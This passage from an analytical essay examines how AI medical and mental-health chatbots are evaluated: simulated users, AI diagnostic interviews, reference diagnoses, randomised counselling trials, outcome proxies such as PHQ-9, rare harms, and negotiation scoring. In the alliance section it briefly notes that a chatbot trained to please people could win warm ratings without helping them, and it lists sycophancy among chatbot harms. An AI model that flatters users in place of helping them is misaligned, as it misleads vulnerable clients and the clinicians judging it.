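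Correct answers were lost both during the conversations and after them. Each model mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of its conversations. On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points because the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants were hardly better than chance at choosing among them, since 39% of the conditions they listed were correct.

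The first problem is that the model doesn't always get the information it needs from the user. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, users had left important information out of their opening message. In seven of those 16, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

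Two other participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues reasonably cite the pair as an example of inconsistent advice for similar messages, but a good interviewer would have asked both people how the headache began.

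The second loss matters less for an AI interviewer that reports to a clinician, because the patient does not have to choose among its suggestions. The trial's participants also decided what to raise, whereas an AI interviewer is supposed to lead the conversation. The trial is therefore better evidence about chatbots that give advice than about systems designed to take a medical history.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% also overstates how much accuracy was lost in the conversation. The scoring favours long lists, because one correct condition is enough, and participants named only 1.3 on average. Someone who rightly decided to go to hospital but wrote down a vague reason would have been marked wrong on conditions.

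### Why simulated users did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in the participant's place. They gave it the scenario and the two questions, and told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and invent no symptoms. It consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario, for a total of 300 conversations.

These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the best course of action in 57.3%. They reproduced roughly half of the drop in naming conditions, so the simulation captured some of the difficulty of passing information through a conversation. But it was a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find hard. When simulated users scored ten points higher at choosing an action on one scenario than on another, real users scored only two to three points higher on average. For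 naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, but the simulation would have given a developer little help in finding the dangerous cases.

The simulated users also varied much less than real people given the same scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated users chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. Some real people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one seems to have held back information to test the model's suggestions.

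The simulated user had the whole scenario in its instructions and no reason to leave anything out. It also made the final choice, and a language model may be better than most people at recognising the plausible suggestion in a list. *The Average Patient* found a similar lack of variety in simulated answers to questionnaires, but the Oxford trial shows the practical effect because it compared the simulation with people doing the same task.

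Exam questions were no better at predicting how real users would do. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. Some models scored above 80% on questions about a condition that fewer than 20% of their users identified.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are 2024 models, and today's are much stronger. They may ask better questions and explain their conclusions more clearly, which could reduce both losses. However, nobody appears to have repeated the trial with them, so it isn't known whether the gap has narrowed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still cites the Oxford trial for what happens when members of the public use a model.

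More recent studies have mostly tested newer models on written messages. One evaluation found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) retested the cases on six leading models. It presented the same information in four formats, including the original structured prompt and a version written as a patient might type it, and concluded that the format changes the models' behaviour.

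This makes the original figure hard to interpret, but it does not show that newer models work better with people. A clinician still decided what to include in the rewritten messages, while a real person with chest pain may leave out the fact that would have identified the case as an emergency.

A new trial could also recruit people with real symptoms. Unlike real patients, the Oxford participants had their symptoms written out for them, but they couldn't check whether the pain got worse when they moved, and they weren't frightened. These differences could have made their results better or worse than real patients' would be.

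### A hundred interviews led by an AI

Mohammadi and colleagues had an AI system interview adult volunteers in Iran by text, in Persian. They used both a plain version of the system and the full version, called PsyCIDRA, which they had earlier tried on simulated patients. Both versions ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, and the diagnosing agent in each could propose up to three diagnoses or none.

The analysis covered 101 people, 52 interviewed by the plain version and 49 by the full one. Two certified psychologists independently read each transcript, without knowing which version had produced it or what the system had concluded. Each decided whether the transcript supported a diagnosis well enough to report one, and if so, which. They disagreed on 21 transcripts, including 13 where only one of them wanted to offer a diagnosis, and settled all 21 by discussion. In the end, they offered a diagnosis for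 43 people and withheld one for 58.

PsyCIDRA agreed with the psychologists on whether to offer or withhold in 79.6% of its cases, and the plain system did so in 65.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.3 to 30.5 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Both figures are also less impressive than they look, because a system that never offered a diagnosis would have agreed with the psychologists on 59% of PsyCIDRA's interviews and 56% of the plain system's. The published counts imply a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.60 for PsyCIDRA and 0.35 for the plain system.

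The researchers also had both diagnosing agents read all 101 transcripts, which gave a clearer result. The full agent matched the psychologists' decision on 81 and the plain agent on 70, a difference of 10.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 18.0). The full agent did better because it was more likely to withhold a diagnosis. It did so for 39 of the 58 people for whom the psychologists had withheld one, compared with 27 for the plain agent. For comparison, the two psychologists had agreed on 88 transcripts before their discussion.

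There is less evidence that the full version was a better interviewer. The psychologists rated it higher for rapport and flow, but slightly lower for diagnostic questioning (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5). That lower score came from one psychologist, while the other rated the full version's questioning marginally higher. The full version also conducted both interviews in which a psychologist thought the AI had mishandled a crisis, although two cases are too few to compare the versions' safety.

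### When the reference comes from the transcript

The psychologists never spoke to the volunteers. They checked the agent's diagnosis using only what the AI interviewer had drawn out, which was also all the information the agent had.

Suppose the woman who forgot her week of little sleep had volunteered, and the interviewer never asked about periods of high energy. The diagnosing agent and both psychologists would probably conclude, wrongly, that she has depression, and the study would record full agreement.

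A better interview could lower the score. If the interviewer had asked about high energy, she might have said she thinks she once felt wonderful for a few days, though she had just changed jobs. One reader might see hypomania in that answer and another might not. Conversely, an interviewer that asked nothing clinically relevant would score perfectly on the decision to offer or withhold a diagnosis, as long as the diagnosing agent recognised that it had no basis for one.

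Mohammadi and colleagues state this limit and call for independent assessments that can bring out evidence missing from the transcript. A small example of why these are needed is that none of the 43 diagnoses in their study was bipolar disorder. A sample of 101 volunteers could easily include nobody who has it, but the results would look the same if the interviewers had missed someone's past highs.

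The volunteers' questionnaires provide a little information from outside the interviews. Seven people reported a current professional diagnosis or follow-up for one, and the psychologists found enough support for a diagnosis in five of those seven transcripts. The other two may have been doing well on treatment, or the interviewer may have failed to ask about their symptoms.

### Using what an earlier clinician found

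Comparing an interview with information from outside the transcript can reveal what the interview missed. *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* (Sikström, Boehme and colleagues, 2025) used as its reference the diagnoses that participants said they had already received from a clinician. The AI interviewer, which used a version of GPT-4 on the TalkToAlba platform, began with open questions, formed a hypothesis and then checked the DSM-5 criteria one by one. Afterwards, a model estimated the likelihood of each of nine disorders from the conversation, and the researchers counted a disorder as present if its likelihood was 50% or more.

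The 303 participants were 248 people with mental health conditions and 55 healthy controls. If a participant reported bipolar disorder and the AI missed it because it never asked about past highs, that would count as an error. The psychologists in the Iranian study could not have detected that error.

Sikström and colleagues report kappas as high as 0.90, but most of these appear to be raw agreement, uncorrected for chance. The paper also gives each disorder's sensitivity (the share of people with the diagnosis the AI identified) and specificity (the share of people without it the AI ruled out). Together with the number of people reporting each diagnosis, these are enough to recalculate kappa.

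| Disorder | People reporting it | Published kappa, AI | Recalculated kappa, AI | Recalculated kappa, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 31 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Obsessive–compulsive disorder | 32 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Bipolar disorder | 45 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Depression | 193 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 186 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

For bipolar disorder, the AI identified 79% of the people who reported the diagnosis, but also flagged 22% of everyone else. Because most participants did not have the disorder, only about four in ten of those it flagged had reported it. The study's main comparison still holds after the correction, since the AI did better than the standard questionnaire for four of the five disorders in the table. But its agreement with the reported diagnoses is much weaker than the published figures suggest.

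The reference diagnosis may itself be wrong, because participants may misremember what a clinician told them or the clinician may have made a mistake. Sikström and colleagues also could not rule out that some participants told the AI their diagnosis.

Even a participant who never named the diagnosis had already talked to at least one clinician about it. Someone with diagnosed bipolar disorder has probably learned that a week of little sleep matters, and may mention it without much prompting. An earlier clinician had therefore done some of the elicitation.

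### Separate interviews with the same patient

A clinician who interviews the patient independently is a better check, because the clinician can ask what the AI did not. The idea predates today's language models. In *Virtual human as a new diagnostic tool*, from 2017, a scripted virtual interviewer and a psychiatrist each assessed the same people for major depression. Neither the psychiatrists nor the patients knew what the virtual interviewer had concluded.

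Recent studies have used parts of this design. *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models* turned a short depression questionnaire into a conversation with a language model. The results agreed with patients' actual diagnoses well beyond chance, although the model tended to underestimate the risk of depression. *Comparative study of an ai-based visual psychophysiological analysis platform and self-report scales* had two psychiatrists interview each patient independently and a more senior colleague settle disagreements. This procedure would provide a strong reference standard for testing an AI interviewer, but the AI in the study analyses video and asks no questions.

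The best-documented trial in a working clinic excluded mental health complaints. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) at a primary care practice in Boston. Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, while a physician watched for safety problems. Eight weeks after the appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output determined each patient's final diagnosis from the chart.

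AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of 98 patients (90%), and its first choice was right for 56%. Doctors rated AMIE's lists about as good as those of the patients' own clinicians when they compared the two without knowing which was which.

However, the clinicians had not worked independently of AMIE. The researchers sent them its transcript and list of diagnoses before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians reported missing the chance to read this material. In 57% of the other 44, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. AMIE had also told the patients which diagnoses it was considering, and clinicians said in interviews that these patients arrived organised, with a coherent story.

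This may have been good for patients, but it weakens the reference. No diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so it rested on clinical judgment, often that of someone who could have read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these patients than for those with a confirming test, perhaps because its suggestions influenced the clinicians, though their complaints may also have been easier to diagnose.

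The study that Microsoft plans at the same hospital could avoid this problem if its physicians don't see the system's output first.

### Separating the interview from the diagnosis

If an AI and a clinician interview the same patient and reach different diagnoses, the cause may be the questions they asked or how they interpreted the answers. An evaluator can separate these causes by having both an AI and a clinician make a diagnosis from each transcript. This clinician should not be the one who conducted the interview, because that person may remember things the transcript leaves out.

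In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 20 have had a period of hypomania. The AI interviewer draws out this history from eight of the 20, and the clinician from 16. The AI judge recognises hypomania in seven of every eight transcripts that describe it, and the clinician judge in six. Neither judge raises false alarms. The table shows how many of the 20 patients each combination of interviewer and judge identifies.

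| | AI judges the transcript | Clinician judges the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| AI conducted the interview | 7 | 6 |
| Clinician conducted the interview | 14 | 12 |

Each row or column gives a different comparison:

- **AI interviews, both judges (7 and 6):** this compares how they interpret what the AI elicited. It is the comparison in the Iranian study. If the clinician's six patients are among the AI's seven, the judges agree on 99 of the 100 patients, with a kappa of 0.92, while both miss 13 of the 20.
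- **Clinician interviews, both judges (14 and 12):** this compares their interpretation of fuller material. Most tests of language models on existing transcripts are of this kind.
- **AI judge, both sets of interviews (7 and 14):** the judge is the same, so the difference comes from the interviews.
- **Clinician judge, both sets of interviews (6 and 12):** this checks whether the clinician's interviews are also more informative to a human reader, or just suit the AI judge.

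In this example, the AI makes better judgments than the clinicians but is worse at interviewing. A study that compared only the AI's own diagnoses with the clinicians' own (7 and 12) would show that the AI did worse, but not that its questions need improving.

Studies with simulated patients have used parts of this design. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o extract facts from its own interviews and the clinicians'. Mohammadi and colleagues paired each of two AI interviewers with each of two AI diagnosers. For three of the four models they tested, most of the improvement in the first diagnosis came from the interviewer. No published study seems to have filled all four cells of the design with real patients and human clinicians.

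### How the first interview changes the second

Real patients remember the first interview, which may prompt them to recall more by the second, as Regier and colleagues noted of the DSM-5 trials. They may also tell a more orderly story, as AMIE's patients did, or give shorter answers because they are tired of repeating themselves.

If the order is randomised, the AI and the clinician each go first with half of the patients, but the effects of going second may not cancel out. In the example, when each goes first, the clinician draws out the history from 80% of the patients who have one, and the AI from 40%. Suppose the AI draws it out from 70% when it follows the clinician, because patients now know that it matters, while the clinician still draws it out from 80% after the AI. Averaged over both orders, the AI's figure is 55%, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 25.

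The evaluator should therefore report the first interviews separately, because no earlier interview could have influenced those patients' answers. Using only first interviews means comparing different groups of patients, so the study needs more people. *Technology-mediated screening interviews for youth mental health* avoided the influence of earlier interviews by giving each young person only one interviewer: a psychiatrist, a chatbot or a robot. With that design, nobody can check whether two interviewers would have reached the same conclusion about the same person.

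Some contamination is easy to prevent. The second interviewer should not see the first one's notes, and neither should give the patient a tentative diagnosis. Mohammadi and colleagues did not send volunteers their diagnostic reports, so a second interview would have been easier to add.

If the clinician talks to the patient in person and the AI types, a judge who reads the transcripts can tell them apart and won't get the patient's tone of voice or expression. Having the clinician type too solves both problems but puts the clinician at a disadvantage, as it probably did in the study by Shi and colleagues.

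Even this design cannot reveal a fact that both interviewers miss, so the evaluator should also interview relatives of at least a sample of the patients.

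## Can later outcomes replace labels in counselling?

Outcomes appeal to evaluators because someone who sees a counsellor when she is miserable wants to feel better, and may not care whether a panel of experts would have approved of every reply. Outcomes can also be easier to agree on. Clinicians often disagree about which of two replies was better, but they can count how many clients recover. If people who talk to an AI counsellor improve more than similar people who don't, the evaluator seems able to judge the counsellor without agreed labels for its replies.

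The evaluator still has to choose an outcome proxy to stand in for the label. Five are common:

| Outcome proxy | What it captures | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom score, such as the PHQ-9 | How often the client has had each symptom lately | After weeks | Scores often fall without any help |
| Functioning | How far problems disrupt work, home life and relationships | After weeks or months | It also depends on money, employers and family |
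| Working alliance | The client's bond with the counsellor and their agreement on goals and tasks | After a session or two | Clients may like a counsellor who avoids hard subjects |
| Retention | Whether the client keeps coming back | Continuously | An engaging product can hold people it doesn't help, and recovered clients leave |
| Crisis events | Suicide attempts, emergencies and hospital admissions | At any time, often after the study ends | They are rare and may go unreported |

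These proxies can give different results within one study. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to use either an app called Limbic Care or a digital workbook. Both taught the same course in CBT, a therapy that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Over six weeks, people spent 3.8 times as long in the app as in the workbook, but symptoms and functioning improved about equally in both groups. An evaluator who measured only engagement would have judged the app a clear success.

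A proxy can also fail to measure what the client wanted help with. The woman who is undecided about her marriage might leave her husband, feel worse for six months and never regret it, but her PHQ-9 score would count against the counsellor.

### Two of the six points

Suppose clients start with an average PHQ-9 score of 15. After eight weeks, the average is 9 for clients with an AI counsellor and 11 for a randomly chosen group without one. The AI group improved by six points and the other group by four, so only two points of the improvement are attributable to the AI. A study of the AI group alone would attribute all six to it.

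Part of the four-point fall is regression to the mean. People tend to join a study when they feel unusually bad, and many will feel somewhat better the next time anyone asks. Suppose everyone who applies scores 9 on average, but the researchers admit only high scorers, who average 15. If scores taken a week or two apart correlate at 0.75, the expected second score for those admitted is:

9 + 0.75 × (15 − 9) = 13.5

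Their scores have dropped 1.5 points before anyone has helped them. Natural recovery can account for much of the remaining drop, because many depressive episodes end on their own. Some people also find other help, or feel better because they expect to.

The workbook group in the Limbic trial shows how large such changes can be. Its members viewed the workbook on screen for an average of 16 minutes over six weeks, yet their PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.7 points. A tenth of them printed it out, and the software couldn't track reading on paper, but so little reading seems unlikely to have produced the whole improvement. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that without an untreated group they cannot tell how much of it was natural recovery or regression to the mean.

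This makes studies without a control group very hard to interpret. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 American adults who used a model trained for mental health support. Some of the researchers work at Slingshot AI, which developed the model. By ten weeks, anxiety had fallen by 0.79 standard deviations and depression by 0.93. In Limbic's workbook group, they fell by 0.76 and 0.59, although the two studies may not have calculated these figures in the same way. Results also varied a lot between Hull and colleagues' participants, 57% of whom were classed as non-responding.

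Random assignment controls for regression to the mean and natural recovery, because both affect the two groups equally. It doesn't prevent bias from clients dropping out later. If six of ten clients improve by ten points and four don't change, the average improvement is six points. If those four stop answering the questionnaires, the average among the rest is ten. Researchers therefore try to analyse everyone they assigned, but they have to make assumptions about the missing scores.

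A trial also has to be large enough to distinguish a two-point difference from luck. PHQ-9 scores within a group might have a standard deviation of 6. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed in each group is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (6 / 2)² ≈ 16 × 9 = 144

If a fifth of participants drop out, the researchers need to recruit 180 per group to end up with 144. Halving the difference they want to detect quadruples the number they need, so detecting a one-point advantage over a good alternative would take 576 people per group, before allowing for dropout.

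### The trials so far

The first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot and was run by the Dartmouth researchers who built it (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*). They used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half were given Therabot for four weeks and the rest went on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. Four weeks later, the total falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points, so people on the waiting list had improved by about as much as the untreated group in the example above.

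*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups over three weeks. One used the AI therapy app ChatMind, another talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third got no intervention. The researchers recruited some participants through another app owned by ChatMind's parent company.

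| AI system | Comparison | People analysed | Extra fall in PHQ-9 with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 210, including those without depression | 3.5 points at four weeks |
| Limbic Care | CBT workbook | 531 | None |
| ChatMind | No treatment | 87 | 2.7 points |
| ChatGPT | No treatment | 103 | 2.5 points |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 104 | 0.2 points |

The results in the last column vary with the comparison group. AI systems did better than nothing but no better than another form of help. People on a waiting list know they aren't getting the treatment and may put off looking for other support, which can make the treatment look more effective.

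Therabot's larger effect could have other explanations. Its participants had more serious problems than Limbic's and used the chatbot for more than six hours on average, while Limbic's used the app for about one hour. The trial team also monitored Therabot's conversations and could step in, so the result reflects a chatbot under human supervision.

The null result from the Limbic trial is more informative than the one from the ChatMind trial. Its confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about one PHQ-9 point over the six weeks. The lack of a difference is more believable because Limbic's own staff wrote the workbook, and a poor workbook would have made the app look better. In the ChatMind trial, the confidence interval around the 0.2-point difference runs from a 2.6-point advantage for the therapy app to a 2.2-point advantage for ChatGPT. The trial was too small to show whether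 the app's therapeutic design helps a good deal or does harm.

Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Kuta and colleagues write that 60% to 65% of each group completed the final questionnaire, but their test for uneven dropout uses higher dropout rates of 66% in the ChatMind group, 47% in the ChatGPT group and 44% in the untreated group. They also point out that neither chatbot's advantage over no treatment reached 3.3 points, a common threshold for a change that patients would notice.

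A trial testing whether the generated conversation itself helps should compare groups that differ only in that conversation. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025) came close by randomly assigning 160 people to either a generative AI version or a scripted, rule-based version of the Woebot chatbot. Neither participants nor researchers knew who had which. But this exploratory trial was too small and too short, at two weeks with no follow-up, to settle whether the generative version relieves symptoms better.

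*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI, published in November 2026. The pooled effect on depression was modest, at 0.21 standard deviations, or about 1.3 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 6. A single trial would need roughly 360 people per group to detect an effect of that size. A stricter calculation widened the confidence interval to include zero. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Only two of the 20 trials had a low risk of bias.

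Other reviews report larger effects, partly because they pool comparisons with different kinds of control group. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* describes an earlier meta-analysis whose control groups included waiting lists, books, usual treatment and virtual-reality therapy. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, which covers university students, separates such comparisons. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations relative to inactive or minimal controls. They were estimated to do slightly worse than other conversational programs, but that estimate came from two comparisons and was very imprecise.

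Even the average effect may be a poor predictor of how well the next system will work. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pools 11 trials and estimates that the effect in a new setting could range from a benefit of 1.50 standard deviations to a worsening of 0.58. The reviews also disagree about anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found almost no effect (0.03), while the review of students found an effect of 0.44 compared with inactive controls.

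Few trials last long enough to show whether improvements persist. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an earlier review that found no substantial effects on depression or anxiety at three months. In *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, Yesil (2026) reports that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce either condition in new and expectant mothers over a year. Shroff (2026) also reports no benefit in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults* describes a randomised trial with more positive results, published in April 2026, but its investigators still considered the AI agent "likely best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool."

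### Do better-rated sessions help people more?

Expert ratings of a session could stand in for slow, expensive trials if they predicted how the client would fare. In CBT, raters usually use the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, scoring a session from 0 to 6 on each of 11 items, such as setting an agenda, understanding the client and choosing suitable techniques. Researchers now use such scales on AI systems too. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes an evaluation in which a chatbot showed remarkable empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to individual users.

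*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) evaluates the technology behind Limbic Care. In the study, 227 people took part in a live session with a plain language model, a model with Limbic's added clinical reasoning system, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. They scored Limbic's system 43% higher than the plain models, and also higher than the therapists. The participants rated it about the same as a human therapist.

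The randomised part of this study measured session quality, not recovery. The outcome data come from people already using the app, some of whom were also seeing a human therapist through Britain's National Health Service. Over about ten weeks, 52% of those with the most exposure to the reasoning system recovered, compared with 33% of those with less.

Nobody assigned these users to high or low exposure. The system is most active in structured therapy sessions, so people who chose to complete those sessions had more exposure to it. They may have been more motivated, less severely ill or better supported by their human therapists, and any of these could explain the difference.

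Limbic has a clear interest in the result. It is venture-funded, with investors including Khosla Ventures, and its chief executive, Ross Harper, is one of the paper's authors. Blind rating protects the transcript comparison reasonably well against this interest, but it does not protect the recovery figures, where the problem is self-selection.

Limbic's earlier work suggests how misleading self-selection can be. Medical Device Network reports that, in a non-randomised study, patients whose therapy included the company's generative AI tool attended 42% more sessions and had a 25% higher recovery rate. While planning their randomised trial, McFadyen and colleagues also found that anxiety had improved by 0.8 points more among patients who had chosen to log in to the app than among those who never had. The advantage disappeared when they assigned the app at random, in a different population.

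Limbic's system had excellent session ratings, but the app built on it reduced symptoms no more than a workbook did. The ratings may still be relevant, because the workbook taught the same material and only 94 app users in the analysis had completed a guided session, the feature most like therapy. These users reported greater gains in daily functioning than active workbook users, but they too had selected themselves. A better test would randomly give half of the app's users access to guided sessions, as McFadyen and colleagues suggest.

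The evidence on ratings of human therapists is equally discouraging. *Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) combined 36 studies to examine adherence (how closely therapists follow the prescribed method) and competence (how skilfully they apply it). The average correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

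The working alliance predicts outcome better than therapist competence does. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) found a correlation of about 0.28 between alliance and outcome across 295 studies. If final PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 6, a client whose alliance is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 1.7 points lower, meaning less severe depression. A therapist whose competence is one standard deviation above average would predict a difference of 0.4 points.

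Asking clients how they get on with the AI is not enough to evaluate it. A client who is already recovering may rate her counsellor more warmly, in which case the improvement causes the alliance. Hull and colleagues also found that early alliance went with better outcomes, but their study cannot show which caused the other. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot's users described a bond comparable to one with a human professional. That is encouraging, but a system trained to please people could earn the same rating without helping them.

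The near-zero correlations for competence are also weak evidence that competence doesn't matter. Most of the therapists in such studies had training and supervision, so their skill varied little, which lowers a correlation just as it lowers an ICC. Unreliable ratings lower it further. Therapists also adapt to their clients. A skilled therapist may abandon the manual because a client is getting worse, so poor adherence can accompany a poor outcome even when it reflects good judgment. Webb and colleagues found that results varied considerably between studies, with stronger links between competence and outcome in studies of depression.

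AI systems differ in quality far more than supervised therapists do, and some of their replies are plainly dangerous. Clinicians' ratings may therefore predict outcomes better for AI than for human therapists, at least at the bottom of the scale, but the studies here don't test this. For now, a high rating shows that clinicians approve of how a session went and is weak evidence that the client will recover.

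### From a whole system to a single reply

If a trial finds the two-point advantage, the evaluator knows that offering this system to these people under these conditions produced better scores than the alternative. The system includes the model, its instructions, the exercises, the reminders and any staff who monitor it. A client may have exchanged hundreds of messages with it. Some replies may have helped her and others may have made things worse, but the total score doesn't show which.

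The same problem affects failures. If the AI never asked a client about her drinking and her depression didn't lift, the reason may be the missed question, or it may be that she lost her job. Another client might recover despite the same mistake. Using each client's outcome to label the replies she received would mislabel many replies, both good and bad.

A chatbot may also have changed or been superseded since its trial. Limbic's participants used the app in June and July 2024, and the paper appeared in January 2026. The ChatGPT group in the ChatMind trial talked mostly to GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models. A trial of last year's version is relevant to this year's, but an update can change how a chatbot handles a particular disclosure, and the trial may not be repeated.

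Researchers can measure the effect of a single decision by randomising it. To study the psychiatrists' dispute over whether a chatbot should say that it is an AI, a developer could include the statement for a random half of its users and omit it for the rest, then compare how many seek professional help and how their symptoms change. The effect of a single rule would probably be small. Detecting a half-point difference on the PHQ-9 would take about 2,300 people per group, which is too many for most clinics but feasible for a company with millions of users. The participants would have to consent, and neither version could be known to be unsafe.

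### Harms too rare for a trial

Serious harm is where outcomes matter most, and ordinary trials are worst at measuring it. Suppose an evaluator observes 300 conversations and none leads to a crisis. If the true rate of such events were p per conversation, and the conversations were independent, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

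(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

A rate of nearly 1% is therefore still compatible with a perfect record. Across a million conversations, that would mean nearly 10,000 crises. You can approximate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of conversations observed, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without an event. More are needed if the same people contribute many conversations, because those aren't independent.

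None of the 322 people assigned to Limbic Care had an event that the trial defined as serious. By the same rule, the true rate among similar people could be as high as 0.9% over six weeks. McFadyen and colleagues had also excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, a sensible precaution that removed the people most likely to have a crisis. Their finding that the app was about as safe as a workbook therefore applies to lower-risk users with common problems.

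User feedback doesn't supply the missing information. Participants rated 1,222 of their conversations with the app and marked only one as harmful, and a therapist judged that one to be benign. A user who was badly upset by a conversation might have closed the app without rating the conversation, and a user whose delusion it had encouraged might have rated it as helpful.

Comparing two systems on rare events is harder still. If serious events happen to one user in 1,000 with the first system and two in 1,000 with the second, a trial would need about 23,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No trial described here is close to that size. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The review listed 22 types of harm but could not establish how often problems such as hallucination and sycophancy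 occur or how they affect users.

Developers can look for rare harms after release, when there are enough users to detect them, but they then lose the randomised comparison. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, so a count of emergencies among users doesn't show how many the chatbot caused. Many users also leave no record of what happened to them afterwards.

### Two different questions

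A defender of expert ratings can accept all of this and reply that ratings are meant to judge whether a reply was reasonable given what the counsellor knew at the time, not to predict symptom scores. Outcomes show whether people do better with the system than without it. Medicine also separates these questions, because a patient can die after a surgeon makes the right decision or survive despite a careless one.

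This reply is right about single decisions. If a user hints at suicide and the chatbot changes the subject, the chatbot has failed, even if the user is fine the next morning. An evaluator can identify that failure without waiting for a death. For dangers like this, ratings of the conversation and tests with simulated users are more useful evidence than later outcomes.

Some items on a rating scale are there only because experts believe they help clients. Setting an agenda, for example, has little value in itself. If a well-designed experiment found that clients did no better when their counsellors set one, there would be no reason to reward an AI for doing it. But a client is entitled to honesty whether or not it lowers her PHQ-9 depression score. Before using a rubric, an evaluator should therefore separate the items included because they are expected to help clients, which outcomes can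 test, from those that protect the client's safety or rights.

Outcomes need the same scrutiny, since the PHQ-9 is a self-report from a client whom the AI may have influenced. A trial that adds a clinician's separate interview or a record of days worked would depend less on the client's own account.

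## How is negotiation scored when each side's interests are hidden?

A negotiation's outcome is known as soon as the two sides agree on terms or walk away, whereas a counselling client's may take months to appear. To judge an agreement, an evaluator has to know the worst terms each side would accept, so most evaluators invent both limits and tell the AI negotiator only its own.

### Dividing the surplus

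Suppose a seller won't take less than 60 for a bicycle and a buyer won't pay more than 100. These are their reservation values. Any price from 60 to 100 leaves both of them at least as well off as walking away, and this range is the zone of possible agreement. Its width, 40, is the surplus, the total gain that a deal makes available. If they agree on 75, the buyer pays 25 less than her limit and the seller gets 15 more than his:

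buyer's share = (100 − 75) / (100 − 60) = 25 / 40 = 0.625

The seller's share is the other 0.375. The price determines only how the two sides divide the 40, but if they fail to agree, neither gets any of it.

The price alone is a poor measure of how well the buyer did. In each row of this table she pays 75:

| Seller's floor | Buyer's ceiling | Surplus | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 40 | 0.625 |
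| 74 | 100 | 26 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 80 | 50 | 0.10 |
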